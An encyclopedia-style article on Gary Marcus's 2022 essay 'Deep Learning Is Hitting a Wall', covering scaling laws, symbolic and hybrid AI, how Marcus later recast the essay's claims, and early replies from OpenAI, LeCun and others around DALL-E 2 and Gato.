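# Gary Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" and the replies to it

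## Deep learning, scaling and symbols as of March 2022

*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* is an essay by the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, published in the science magazine Nautilus on 10 March 2022. Marcus argued that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, might soon gain less and less from increases in scale, and that AI needed to combine it with an older method, symbol manipulation. Prominent researchers and company leaders rejected the argument, some with open mockery, and the title has since become a stock phrase for any suspected slowdown in AI. Marcus wrote for readers who had heard of GPT-3 and scaling laws, and he was joining a dispute already more than fifty years old.

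### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, arranged in layers and joined by connections. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number, and these numbers are the network's parameters. Marcus's 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* uses the example of handwritten digits to explain how a network is usually trained. The input units take in the pixels of an image, the output units stand for the possible answers, 0 to 9, and the hidden layers are in between. A network with several hidden layers is "deep", and deep learning means training such networks to find patterns in data.

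At the start the numbers are arbitrary and the answers are mostly wrong. But every training image has a label giving the correct digit, so the program can measure the error. A procedure called back-propagation works out how much each connection contributed to that error, and another, gradient descent, shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces it. After enough images the network identifies most digits correctly, even in images that were not in its training set, without anyone having written rules for recognizing them.

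In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton set a record on ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, with a network of 60 million parameters. The network learned from roughly a million labelled pictures in about a thousand categories. Such learning works best when new cases resemble the training cases. Marcus calls this interpolation, filling in between known examples, and contrasts it with extrapolation, going beyond them. Since the 1990s, he has based much of his case against relying on deep learning on this distinction.

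### Large language models and GPT-3

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. The text needs no labels, because the token that comes next serves as the right answer. To produce new text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

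GPT-3 was the best known of these models when Marcus wrote. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, presented it in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave its size as 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model that uses all its parameters at every step. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, about 60% of them from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and the rest from other web text, books and Wikipedia.

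GPT-3 attracted attention because it needed so little instruction. Until then, a language model usually had to be trained further on thousands of examples of a task to do it well. A user could give GPT-3 a few English phrases with their French translations, add another English phrase, and let the model continue, with no change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction and 71.2% with a batch of worked examples before the question. It beat systems that had been trained specifically for such questions and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. Readers also had trouble telling its news articles from ones written by people.

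Brown and colleagues also listed many of GPT-3's faults. Its long passages lost coherence or contradicted themselves. It struggled with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and it did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same sense in two sentences. A bug in a filter had also left some test questions in the training text, and retraining would have cost too much. The team estimated that the overlap made little difference on most tests and marked the results it might have affected.

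### Scaling and scaling laws

Scaling means improving a model by giving it more parameters, training data and computation. Language models grew from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, and GPT-3 was then ten times larger than the previous record. Much of the later dispute depends on the phrase "scaling alone", which means scaling without any new method or component.

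Much of the case for scaling rested on measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many models, ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary), on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, a number that expresses how badly it predicts text outside the training set. The loss fell so smoothly as the models grew that researchers could forecast the results of larger training runs from smaller ones. This regular relationship between prediction error and size, data and computation is called a scaling law. A network's proportions, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered by comparison. But size, data and computation had to grow together. If either the model or the data stayed fixed, the gains from enlarging the other soon shrank.

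In the same work, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, whether from one million to two million or from one billion to two billion. Each further 5% cut therefore requires adding twice as many parameters as the one before, even when the scaling law holds perfectly. Diminishing returns were part of the finding from the beginning. The "wall" in the essay's title has to mean something worse, either that the curve flattens sooner than expected or that the loss keeps falling while the abilities people care about stop improving.

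Kaplan and colleagues did not see the curve flatten within the range they tested, but they noted that it must eventually, since the loss cannot fall to zero. Scaling laws are also not laws in the physicist's sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local empirical models, because different experimental set-ups give different slopes.

GPT-3 was in part a test of whether the curve would continue. Brown and colleagues followed it through another hundredfold increase in computation and found little or no departure from it. They also reported that models with lower loss scored better across a broad range of language tasks, which the curve alone does not guarantee. One benchmark, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage, a word that can be predicted only from the whole passage. Doubling model size between two record-holding systems had raised the score by just 1.5 percentage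 points, and critics took this as a sign that adding hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 then beat the record by 8 points with no worked examples and by 18 with them.

Yet the same team, which had built the largest language model in the world, did not expect scaling alone to be enough. Two years before Marcus's essay, they wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction" (the next-word training described above) "is likely to hit limits" and that some other approach would probably have to supplement it. They named learning goals from human judgements, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adding images as candidates, but did not include symbols.

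### Symbols and hybrid systems

In this debate, a symbol is a code that stands for something. In ASCII, a standard code for text, the binary number 01000001 stands for the letter A. Symbol manipulation applies exact rules to such codes and to variables, as algebra, logic and ordinary software do. Marcus's essay gives an example from algebra. If x = y + 2 and y = 12, replacing y with 12 and adding 2 gives x = 14.

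The example is trivial, but it has a property that Marcus cares about a great deal. The rule works for any number, however different it is from those already tried. The copy command in a word processor likewise works on any stretch of any document. A network that has learned from examples may do very well on new cases, but nothing guarantees this, and one has to test the network to find out.

Marcus grants that symbolic systems can be clunky and that they did badly at recognising images and speech, where nobody managed to write down adequate rules. Spell-checking can be done with either rules or data. The older approach used rules about likely slips, such as doubled or swapped letters, to turn "teh" into "the". A company with Google's data can instead look at how millions of users corrected themselves.

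A hybrid or neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with symbol manipulation. Marcus's best-known example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's sister company DeepMind. It uses neural networks with tree search, a method from the 1950s that steps through possible moves and the replies to them. The term is broad enough to include both programs with hand-written rules at their core and programs that pair a learned network with a conventional search procedure.

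### The quarrel before 2022

Neural networks and symbolic AI are about equally old, and by the late 1950s their supporters had drifted into separate camps. In 1969 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the symbolic school, and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of perceptrons, the simple networks that Frank Rosenblatt had championed. They proved that the simplest networks could do very little and doubted that more complex ones would do much better, which turned out to be too pessimistic. Enthusiasm cooled for over a decade, and Rosenblatt lost some of his funding. Networks came back in the 1980s, and many of their advocates now presented them as a replacement for symbols in theories of the mind. In 1990 Hinton tried to reconcile the two approaches by editing a special journal issue on building symbol structures out of neural networks. Networks fell out of favour again in the early 2000s,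 but the ImageNet result of 2012 made deep learning the dominant technique in AI within a few years. This is largely Marcus's account, and he is not neutral. He attributes the neglect of symbols after 2012 more to "bad blood" than to any scientific argument.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the researchers behind deep learning's success, appear repeatedly in the dispute over the essay. Hinton worked at Google and the University of Toronto. LeCun worked at New York University and was chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta). Bengio worked at the University of Montreal, where he directed the research institute Mila. In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) named them joint winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep neural networks.

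The three had already argued against symbols in 2015, when they ended a survey article in *Nature* with a call to replace the rule-based handling of symbolic expressions with operations on large vectors (long lists of numbers). Noema later reprinted the passage in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. According to Marcus, Hinton gave a talk at Stanford the same year that compared symbols to the aether, the substance that physicists once wrongly believed to carry light, and told Marcus to go away when he asked about it in the coffee break. By July 2021 the three were writing more calmly about the shortcomings of their method, but *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) still described an approach that treats "learning representations from data as the essence of intelligence". The Next Web's *Pioneers of deep learning think its future is gonna be lit* (2021)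 reported that they believed neural networks would overcome their weaknesses without help from symbolic AI.

### Gary Marcus before the essay

Marcus came to this debate through children's grammar. Young English speakers say "goed" and "breaked", and in the 1980s psychologists had two explanations. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince held that children have a rule, "add -ed", and apply it whenever they can't remember an irregular form. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had built a neural network that suggested no rule was necessary. The psychologists Seidenberg and Plaut describe the network as taking the sound of a verb's present tense and producing the sound of its past tense, using the same procedure for regular and irregular verbs.

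Marcus took up the question in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *On rules and exceptions* (1993), with Pinker as his adviser. He examined 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances by 83 children. Errors like "goed" were rare. They also did not become more common as regular verbs took up a larger share of what the children heard and said, although a network that simply absorbed the majority pattern would be expected to make more of them. His second argument came from German, where the plural ending -s is the default although only a minority of nouns take it. Marcus concluded that children apply a symbolic rule. Supporters of the network account disputed this interpretation for years.

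His later work widened the point. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) opens with an example: people told "if glork then frum", and then "glork", will infer "frum", though the words mean nothing. Marcus asked whether networks without symbols could account for such inferences, and found that the networks of the day generalised well only to cases close to their training examples. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of invented sentences. The infants could then tell when the pattern changed, even in sentences made entirely of new words. Marcus recalled in an interview for the Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021) that the networks could not do this. He still argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that the mind could well be a neural network, so long as its organisation allows it to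 manipulate symbols, and he sketched several ways in which that might work.

He also started companies based on these ideas. Geometric Intelligence, which had a staff of 15, worked on machine learning that needs less data, according to Bloomberg Law (2016). Uber bought it in December 2016 and put Marcus in charge of its new AI laboratory, which he left after about three months. In 2019 he, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three others launched Robust.AI to give robots common sense, and he was still its executive chairman when the essay came out. By then he had both a scholarly and a commercial interest in alternatives to pure deep learning, much as his opponents at Google and Facebook had a commercial interest in deep learning.

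In the first heading of *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus had already asked whether deep learning was "approaching a wall", and he answered that it might well be. He set out ten concerns, including how much data it needed and how poorly it handled sentence structure. Some of his evidence came from Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who had added a single irrelevant sentence to passages in a reading test and seen the average accuracy of sixteen systems drop from 75% to 36%. Marcus wanted to supplement deep learning with other techniques, not abandon it. But he was writing more than two years before GPT-3, and his targets were mostly image classifiers, game players and small language systems.

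Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who studies common-sense reasoning, made a similar case to a general audience in *Rebooting AI* (2019). They argued that machines would need a deep understanding of the world, and that statistics over ever larger collections of data would not supply it. By November 2021 Marcus was criticizing GPT-3 and similar models. He told Anja Kaspersen of the Carnegie Council the old joke about the drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He thought the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, was the most powerful streetlight anybody had ever built, but said that "as far as I can tell the answer isn't there".

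## What the essay argued and what it predicted

Four months after that interview, Marcus made his case to a wider public in Nautilus. The essay's subtitle, "What would it take for artificial intelligence to make real progress?", describes its contents more accurately than the title does. Marcus first explains what he thinks deep learning gets wrong, then why making it bigger may not help, and then why symbols might help.

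### The argument in order

The essay begins with Geoffrey Hinton's statement at a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Marcus writes that by 2022 it had not replaced a single radiologist. He complains that AI as a field keeps overpromising and only occasionally delivers. He then quotes Hinton's November 2020 claim that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything" and answers, "I seriously doubt it."

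Hinton's line comes from a 2020 interview, MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton*. In the same sentence, Hinton added that there would have to be "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs", and he gave the transformer as an example. He also wanted a massive increase in scale but didn't think it was enough. The magazine cut the sentence short in its headline, and Marcus quotes the short version.

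Marcus first argues that deep learning recognises patterns and works best "when all we need are rough-ready results". He asked his iPhone to find an old picture of a rabbit, and it did so at once, though he had never labelled the picture. The same software sometimes confuses baby photos of his two children, which does no harm, but a single error in radiology or driving can kill someone. Marcus worries most about outliers, his term for cases that differ a lot from the training data. He gives two examples of what he considers failures of extrapolation. In one, a Tesla that was driving itself came upon someone standing in the road with a stop sign in hand. It recognised neither the person nor the sign, so the driver had to take over. In the other, an image-recognition system labelled an apple as an iPod because a paper note reading "iPod" was in front of it.

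He then makes the same complaint about language. GPT-3 writes fluently, but when he and Ernest Davis gave it a story about someone mixing grape juice into cranberry juice, it continued the story with the drinker's death. Other people had found it encouraging suicide, producing toxic language and spreading misinformation. OpenAI's attempt to fix these problems led to a system that made up expert opinion on the benefits of eating a sock. Researchers at DeepMind had catalogued 21 problems with such models in December 2021 but, in Marcus's judgement, offered no compelling solutions.

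Most of the controversy came from the part of the essay about a popular remedy, using more data and bigger models. Marcus introduces the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called *Moore's Law for Everything*. According to Marcus, Altman expected that within a few years computers could think, read legal documents and give medical advice. "Maybe, but maybe not," Marcus writes, and gives his reasons.

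Marcus objects that the scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which he does not accept as understanding them. He also argues that tests of intelligence are easy to game. Chatbots have done well on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, by acting paranoid or uncooperative. The scaling laws are also only observations, he says, and may not last. Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in computer chips, held for decades and then arguably slowed. Finally, he suggests that the gains from scaling may already be slowing. That suggestion needs different evidence from his objection about word prediction, which could be right even if the gains never slowed.

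Marcus then warns self-driving car makers, who had largely bet on scaling, that tens of billions of dollars "could turn out to be for naught" if the bet fails.

Marcus asks, "What else might we need?", and spends the rest of the essay answering. His main evidence is the NetHack Challenge of 2021, a contest in playing an old dungeon game, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. He suspects that it won because the game builds a new dungeon every time, so memorised sequences of moves are little use. He also distinguishes having symbols from processing them by algebra-like rules, and thinks researchers often confuse the two. He writes that the algebra is what is "really at stake", since neural networks arguably have symbols already. An embedding, the list of numbers that a network uses to represent a word, looks to him much like the ASCII code for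 a letter.

In a long historical passage, Marcus then accuses Hinton of campaigning against symbols. Besides the talk comparing them to the aether, he cites Hinton telling a gathering of European Union leaders that more money for symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake", like investing in internal combustion engines in the era of electric cars. Marcus believes this antagonism has harmed the field and that nobody has given "a compelling scientific explanation" for it. The 2020 interview he quoted near the start doesn't fit the charge very well. In it, Hinton told MIT Technology Review that the symbolic approach was "a perfectly reasonable thing to try". His reason for disagreeing with it was a guess that symbols exist out in the world while the brain works on large vectors of neural activity. That guess is a weak explanation, and the remark to the European leaders was dismissive, but Hinton's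 position was less uniformly hostile than Marcus makes it look.

Marcus gives four reasons for preferring hybrid systems:

- Much of the world's knowledge, from recipes to history, exists mainly or only in symbolic form. Relearning all of it from scratch would be an "excessive and foolhardy burden".
- Deep learning on its own still struggles with something as orderly as arithmetic.
- Symbols are better suited to complex reasoning, exact calculation, relations between parts and wholes, and searching large databases. Engineers can also check symbolic programs by formal proof, as they do with microprocessor designs.
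- Neural networks are black boxes. When one gives a wrong answer, its makers often don't know why, or what to do except gather more data.

Arithmetic turns up under both the second and the third, so there is some overlap.

"For the first time in 40 years," Marcus writes at the end of the essay, "I finally feel some optimism about AI." He compares good AI to stainless steel, which is stronger than any of its ingredients, and imagines a world in which iron makers and carbon lovers shout at each other and never think of combining the two materials. He counts AlphaGo as a hybrid, along with AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. He reports that groups at IBM, Intel, Google, Facebook and Microsoft had started to invest seriously in hybrid methods.

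### The claims and their hedges

Much of the essay describes AI as it stood in early 2022 or argues about the past. It makes fewer claims that later events could test, and Marcus hedged the most famous of them. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", and that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

He cites two papers as evidence and describes both more strongly than their abstracts warrant. He says that scaling "starts to falter" on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Rae and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, compared models of up to 280 billion parameters and found that logical and mathematical reasoning gained less from size than reading comprehension or fact-checking did. This supports him on reasoning. But identifying toxic language was among the tasks that gained most, though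 a model that can identify such language may still produce it. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, a paper on Google's family of conversational models, found that size alone brought "less improvements" in safety and factual grounding than in the quality of conversation. Marcus restates this finding as a claim that bigger models are "no more trustworthy".

The table lists the essay's main claims and, in the last column, the kind of result that would count against each one. Marcus mostly leaves the reader to work out what those results would be.

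| Claim | How firmly Marcus puts it | Evidence he offers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning is reaching the limits of scaling | "may already"; "perhaps already approaching" | Rae and colleagues; Thoppilan and colleagues | Larger models that keep gaining as fast as before on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense |
| Size makes models more fluent but "no more trustworthy" | No hedge | Thoppilan and colleagues | Safety and accuracy that rise with size alone |
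| Scaling laws could stop holding | "might not hold forever" | The slowing of Moore's law | Nothing that could happen in a limited time |
| The measures that improve with scale miss "genuine comprehension" | No hedge | Chatbots that game the Turing test; the nature of word prediction | Success through scaling on an agreed test of comprehension |
| AI will have to return to symbol manipulation | "very likely" | NetHack; the role of symbols in nearly all software | A trustworthy general system that manages without it |
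| Hybrids are the best way forward | "seems" | The four reasons; AlphaGo and AlphaFold2 | Purely neural systems that do better than hybrids |
| Deep learning is "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs | "In time we will see" | The errors described earlier in the essay | Trustworthy AI built mostly out of deep learning |
| Machines are "a long way" from genuinely understanding language | No hedge | Mistakes by GPT-3 and similar systems | Such understanding arriving soon afterwards |

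These claims differ considerably in how easily they could be proved wrong. Almost everyone would accept that scaling laws might not hold forever, and Kaplan and colleagues had written that their curve must flatten eventually. The sentence about scaling limits is riskier because it includes the word "already". Strictly speaking, the word "may" makes it compatible with any outcome. But a reader who took Marcus's warning seriously in March 2022 would have expected the next few larger models to disappoint, at least on reasoning and common sense, and would have had to reconsider if they didn't.

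Marcus sets no deadline for any of this. The only deadlines in the essay come from people he criticises. Hinton gave five years for radiology, and Altman gave a few years for thinking computers. Marcus also does not say how small a gain has to be before returns count as diminished, or what score on which test would show comprehension. The closest he comes to a target is Rosey the Robot, a science-fiction housekeeper who can interpret all sorts of requests and act on them safely. He says that AI is "nowhere near" her ordinary intelligence.

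Marcus also names no task that deep learning will never be able to do. His most absolute sentence, "No single AI approach will ever be enough on its own", is about building general intelligence, and a single method might get very far toward that and still fall short. This vagueness makes it hard to give him much credit for a forecast. An essay in a popular science magazine does not need to set terms for a bet, but without them both sides could later claim that the same events proved them right.

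Marcus was more specific a month after publication, when Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press interviewed him about the essay. He said that no existing system could watch a film and tell you who did what to whom, and that "we're not going to have them next year" (Hendrix, 2022, *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*). The essay contains no prediction that names both a task and a date. Marcus also said in the interview that "none of these problems are impossible".

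### The title

The essay's title overstates both how sure Marcus was and how much he was claiming. The word "wall" doesn't appear in the text. The sentence closest to the title is hedged with "may" and "perhaps", and it concerns one way of improving deep learning rather than deep learning as a whole. The evidence for it comes from "some measures". Marcus had been more careful in 2018, when he asked whether deep learning was approaching a wall.

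Marcus told Hendrix that he had chosen the title himself, and that it was perhaps his fault that it could be read in two ways. One reading was that "we can't go any further". The other, which he had intended, was that deep learning faced a serious obstacle and needed a way around it. He called this "more moderate than people realize". In the same interview he said that deep learning was making steady progress and that he saw only "hints of a slowdown". As one hint he cited work at the AI company Anthropic in which, as he recalled, a measure of toxicity had levelled off at around 80% as the data grew. He wasn't sure whether he had included this in the essay, which doesn't mention it.

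Even on the moderate reading, Marcus was making a strong claim. He told Hendrix that language models do not understand what they are talking about, "and it's a wall that I don't think current techniques can go past". He evidently believed that progress was continuing in many directions but had more or less stopped in the one he cared about. This position is coherent and explains how he could praise new discoveries and keep the title. But it is hard to infer from the title alone, and Marcus later remarked that few people had read further.

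On the essay's second anniversary, Marcus wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would change little apart from updating the examples and "slightly softening the title". The softer title would have made clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all of them.

### How Marcus later described the essay

Marcus has summarised the essay many times, including three times in its first ten weeks, and the summaries don't agree. On 9 April 2022 he told four people on Twitter who had ridiculed the title, including Altman and LeCun, that "this is what the article was actually about: compositionality". *Gary Marcus*, a page on a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, preserves the message. Compositionality means working out the meaning of a whole from its parts and how they are arranged, as when a reader tells a red cube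 on a blue cube from a blue cube on a red one. In the interview with Hendrix, published on 10 April, he said that the belief in scaling "is really what I was attacking". In May, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, he called the essay the latest step in his "long-standing campaign to integrate symbol-manipulation" into AI.

Scaling and symbols are major themes of the essay, but compositionality gets little attention. Marcus never uses the word, and the idea appears mainly in half a sentence under his third reason for hybrids, where he says that symbols are better at representing "relationships between parts and wholes". Compositionality had been central to his work for decades, and he may well have had it in mind throughout. But his message came just after OpenAI had presented DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from descriptions and that got coloured cubes wrong. This gave him a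 fresh and very visible example that wasn't available when he wrote the essay.

Marcus's *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, from November 2023, gives the fullest summary of the essay. In it, he correctly recalled suggesting that deep learning "might be approaching a wall", but misdated the essay by ten days. He then listed six things he had argued in the essay.

The essay plainly contains the first, that scale is not everything, and most of the fourth, that reliability would continue to be a problem. Marcus discusses unreliability throughout, and a reader could infer that he expected it to last, at least until the field adopted hybrid systems.

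The second point is that the field had "no serious solution" to compositionality. The half-sentence about parts and wholes implies that neural networks handle compositionality less well than symbols do. Marcus added the rest of the argument later.

The third is that hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact, "were not going away". The essay gives several examples, including the sock and a chatbot's claim that Bill Gates invented COVID-19, but it doesn't use the word "hallucination" or predict that the problem would persist. Marcus wrote only that researchers trying to patch such problems had "thus far come up dry". The fifth point also adds a forecast. In 2022 he described misinformation as unsolved, but not as "unlikely to be solved soon".

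According to the sixth, large language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, and the field needed a new paradigm. The abbreviation occurs once in the essay, where Marcus says that trying to build AGI without the world's symbolic knowledge would be a foolhardy burden, a point about difficulty more than possibility. But he also wrote that no single approach would ever be enough for "general artificial intelligence", and language models without symbols are a single approach. The conclusion about AGI therefore follows from the text, though he didn't state it in those terms. "New paradigm" fits the essay less well, because he had presented hybrids as the revival of an old idea.

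All six points on the list are recognisably Marcus's, and none contradicts the essay. But the list tends to restate his descriptions of faults in the systems of 2022 as predictions that those faults would persist, which makes the essay look more like a successful forecast than it was.

Marcus checked the essay more thoroughly in his anniversary article, going through about twenty passages in order and marking most of them "still true". Several were not predictions, such as the remark that few fields have seen so much hype. He left a few open, including the claim that deep learning would prove a tiny part of trustworthy AI. He did not grade the sentence about scaling limits and diminishing returns, although it is the closest thing in the essay to a forecast. He wrote that the essay implied throughout that scaling might not solve the problems he had described.

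The sentence "Indeed, we may already be running into scaling limits" was left out again a year later. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, published in Fortune, Marcus (2025) reprinted the two paragraphs he considered central to the essay, on comprehension and Moore's law, and ended the quotation just before that sentence.

Yet Marcus took credit for the phrase "diminishing returns" when Leah Hoffmann interviewed him for Communications of the ACM, soon after AlphaFold's Nobel Prize in 2024. In Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, she mentions that several people now saw diminishing returns from language models, and he replies, "That is a phrase that I coined in a 2022 essay". He did not coin the phrase, which economists had used for generations. In December 2017 François Chollet, a Google researcher, wrote that deep learning had "entered diminishing returns territory"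 in vision and speech, and Marcus printed that remark at the head of his own 2018 paper. At most he was early in applying the phrase to large language models.

He also told Hoffmann that the essay was "about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI", and this has become his standard description. It is a reasonable inference from the text, but the essay's own claim was about limits to scaling rather than AGI, and it was qualified with "may".

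It also narrows the subject. In 2022 he was criticising deep learning in general, from photo tagging to self-driving cars. By February 2025 his key claim was about "pure scaling of LLMs", or large language models. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus argued that the industry's turn to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had borne out his view that AI would need new techniques. But training a neural network to reason by reinforcement learning is still deep learning. Such models are evidence against relying on scaling alone, but they do not show that deep learning had hit a wall. They support the case for hybrids only to the extent that they rely on symbols. Marcus said they did "to some extent", because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had used a rule-based system to check some of its R1 model's answers during training.

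In the same article, Marcus acknowledged "one more huge advance" since the essay, apparently GPT-4, and said that he had been "agnostic" in 2022 about how many more leaps there would be. He did not say in the essay how many to expect, so one leap confirms it no more than none or five would have. He also admitted that he had not foreseen how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing long reports from web sources, might work.

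On 9 May, Marcus (2026) corrected other people's memories of the essay, writing on X that it had not been about "AI's potential upper limits". He is right, since he had ended it more hopeful about AI than he had been in decades. He said he had argued that scaling pure language models would not lead to AGI and that the field would have to add symbolic tools. He now saw this happening in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, because it uses code interpreters and other conventional software. Later that month, Marcus (2026) wrote that neurosymbolic AI was "saving deep learning from hitting the wall", and that this was exactly what he had said in the essay.

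"Exactly" is too strong, but the essay did recommend combining the two methods, and it counted AlphaGo, which uses conventional tree search, as a success for hybrids. So Marcus did not invent his broad definition afterwards to rescue the argument. But nearly any useful AI product runs some ordinary software alongside its neural network. If a code interpreter is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, it is very hard to say what would count as a success for deep learning alone.

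## The first replies from researchers and company leaders

The essay divided Twitter as soon as it came out. Marcus later estimated that hundreds of people there loved it and thousands hated it. The psychologist Paul Bloom recommended it on 11 March as an "excellent discussion" of why intelligence requires symbols. The best-known critics joined in about four weeks later, when they could cite new work from OpenAI against it.

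### DALL-E 2 and the jokes about the title

On 6 April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a program that turns a written description into a picture. Kahn's report for Fortune, *Move over, Photoshop* (2022), opened with the example of a corgi on a beach in a picture that looked like an old photograph. The pictures measured 1,024 pixels on each side, up from 256 in the first DALL-E of January 2021. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* noted that users could also replace one element of an image with another. Only a limited number of people had access at first.

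DALL-E 2 combined two recent techniques. OpenAI had trained a pair of networks, together called CLIP, on images and their captions until a picture and a matching description produced similar lists of numbers. It had trained another network by diffusion, which means gradually adding noise to pictures and teaching the network to remove it. Guided by CLIP's numbers for a description, this network could make a new picture to match. When asked for an astronaut riding a horse, DALL-E 2 placed the astronaut on the horse's back with his hands out in front, although nobody had written rules about astronauts or horses. TechTalks' *DALL-E 2, the future of AI research, and OpenAI’s business model* (2022) called this consistency the main advance over earlier programs and found the examples impressive even if OpenAI had cherry-picked them.

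Sam Altman promoted DALL-E 2 on Twitter by asking people to suggest descriptions and posting the results. His blog post on the launch was mostly about work and forecasting. Sam Altman (2022) expected AI to make some jobs "not very relevant" and took DALL-E 2 as a reminder that predictions about AI are very hard to make. He wrote that a decade earlier, most people had expected AI to affect physical labour before mental labour.

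He was less thoughtful about critics. That April he posted a jibe about a "mediocre deep learning skeptic", which didn't answer the essay's arguments. Marcus quotes the phrase as a description of himself in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*. He had good reason to think he was the target, because the picture with the post resembled the artwork on the Nautilus essay.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, mocked the essay by using DALL-E 2 to illustrate its title, but the program garbled the words. Marcus recalls this with "eternal amusement". OpenAI's researchers had already acknowledged in their paper that DALL-E 2 had trouble with text and complex scenes. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach contributed a meme that Marcus thought was the funniest of all. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus also lists Elon Musk among the people who ridiculed the essay.

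Marcus replied to the tweets straight away. According to TechTalks, he said the DALL-E 2 paper proved some of the points he had been making. He sent his message to Altman and LeCun about compositionality the same week.

### What a demonstration can answer

A good picture proves that a program can do something at least once, but Marcus had not named a task that he said was impossible. Much of his complaint was about how often deep learning goes wrong, and a handful of successes is weak evidence of that. Suppose a program draws a certain scene correctly three times out of ten, and its maker tries ten times and posts the best result. The chance of getting at least one good picture is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so the public sees an almost perfect record from a program that usually fails. Altman invited people to suggest descriptions, which helped because strangers were setting the tasks, but he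 could still choose which results to post.

Measuring reliability means fixing the tasks in advance, running many tests, and counting the failures. Even if a program gets 300 out of 300 right, a statistician can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. That is enough assurance for an illustrator, who can ask for another picture if the first is bad, but far too little for a car. Making pictures is the sort of low-stakes work that Marcus had already granted deep learning could do.

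DALL-E 2 was better evidence against the essay's title, because its pictures were larger and more detailed than those the original DALL-E had made 15 months earlier. But the improvement came with new techniques, and TechTalks concluded that researchers could still "squeeze more out of neural networks" if they chose the right design. DALL-E 2 therefore showed that deep learning was still advancing, but not that scaling alone was enough. Altman and Brockman had a reasonable objection to the title but hardly addressed the essay's argument.

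Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested a different kind of test. In Bongard problems, a person has to find the rule that separates two groups of simple drawings, which may depend on a concept such as sameness or number. Mitchell wrote that an AI system able to solve these would convince her of real progress towards human-level intelligence. Until then she would admire programs like DALL-E 2 but "not mistake them for progress toward general intelligence". She was writing about general intelligence more than reliability, and she was not defending the essay.

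Her caution did not catch on. In slides for a later talk, Marcus recalled that after DALL-E 2 many people thought AGI was imminent and "Scale is all you need" became a slogan. It even appeared on T-shirts. He wrote in the slides that mocking sceptics became a meme in May 2022, and gave a post by Yann LeCun as the example.

LeCun had put that post on Facebook on 7 May, adding to what Marcus calls a "months-long chorus of remarks about hitting walls". He also made a serious objection, which Marcus reports fairly, that the title was too broad because deep learning includes more than large language models. Marcus answered in 2025 that no other kind of deep learning had solved reasoning or hallucination either. That may be a reason to doubt the alternatives, but an unsolved problem isn't necessarily a wall. LeCun was right that the title went far beyond the evidence on language models.

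### Gato and "The Game is Over"

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network that could do hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry. Earlier systems had usually needed a separate network for each kind of work. The Decoder reported that Gato had 1.18 billion parameters, about 150 times fewer than GPT-3. It also reported that the largest of Gato's three versions performed best, which gave supporters of scaling a reason to try a larger one.

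A writer at The Next Web was unimpressed by Gato, comparing it to a games console that comes with 600 games and arguing that a general intelligence could learn new tasks without training for them beforehand. The writer also called Gato a bundle of narrow models, which is wrong because all the tasks share one set of parameters. But the writer was right that doing many tasks after training on all of them is different from learning a new one.

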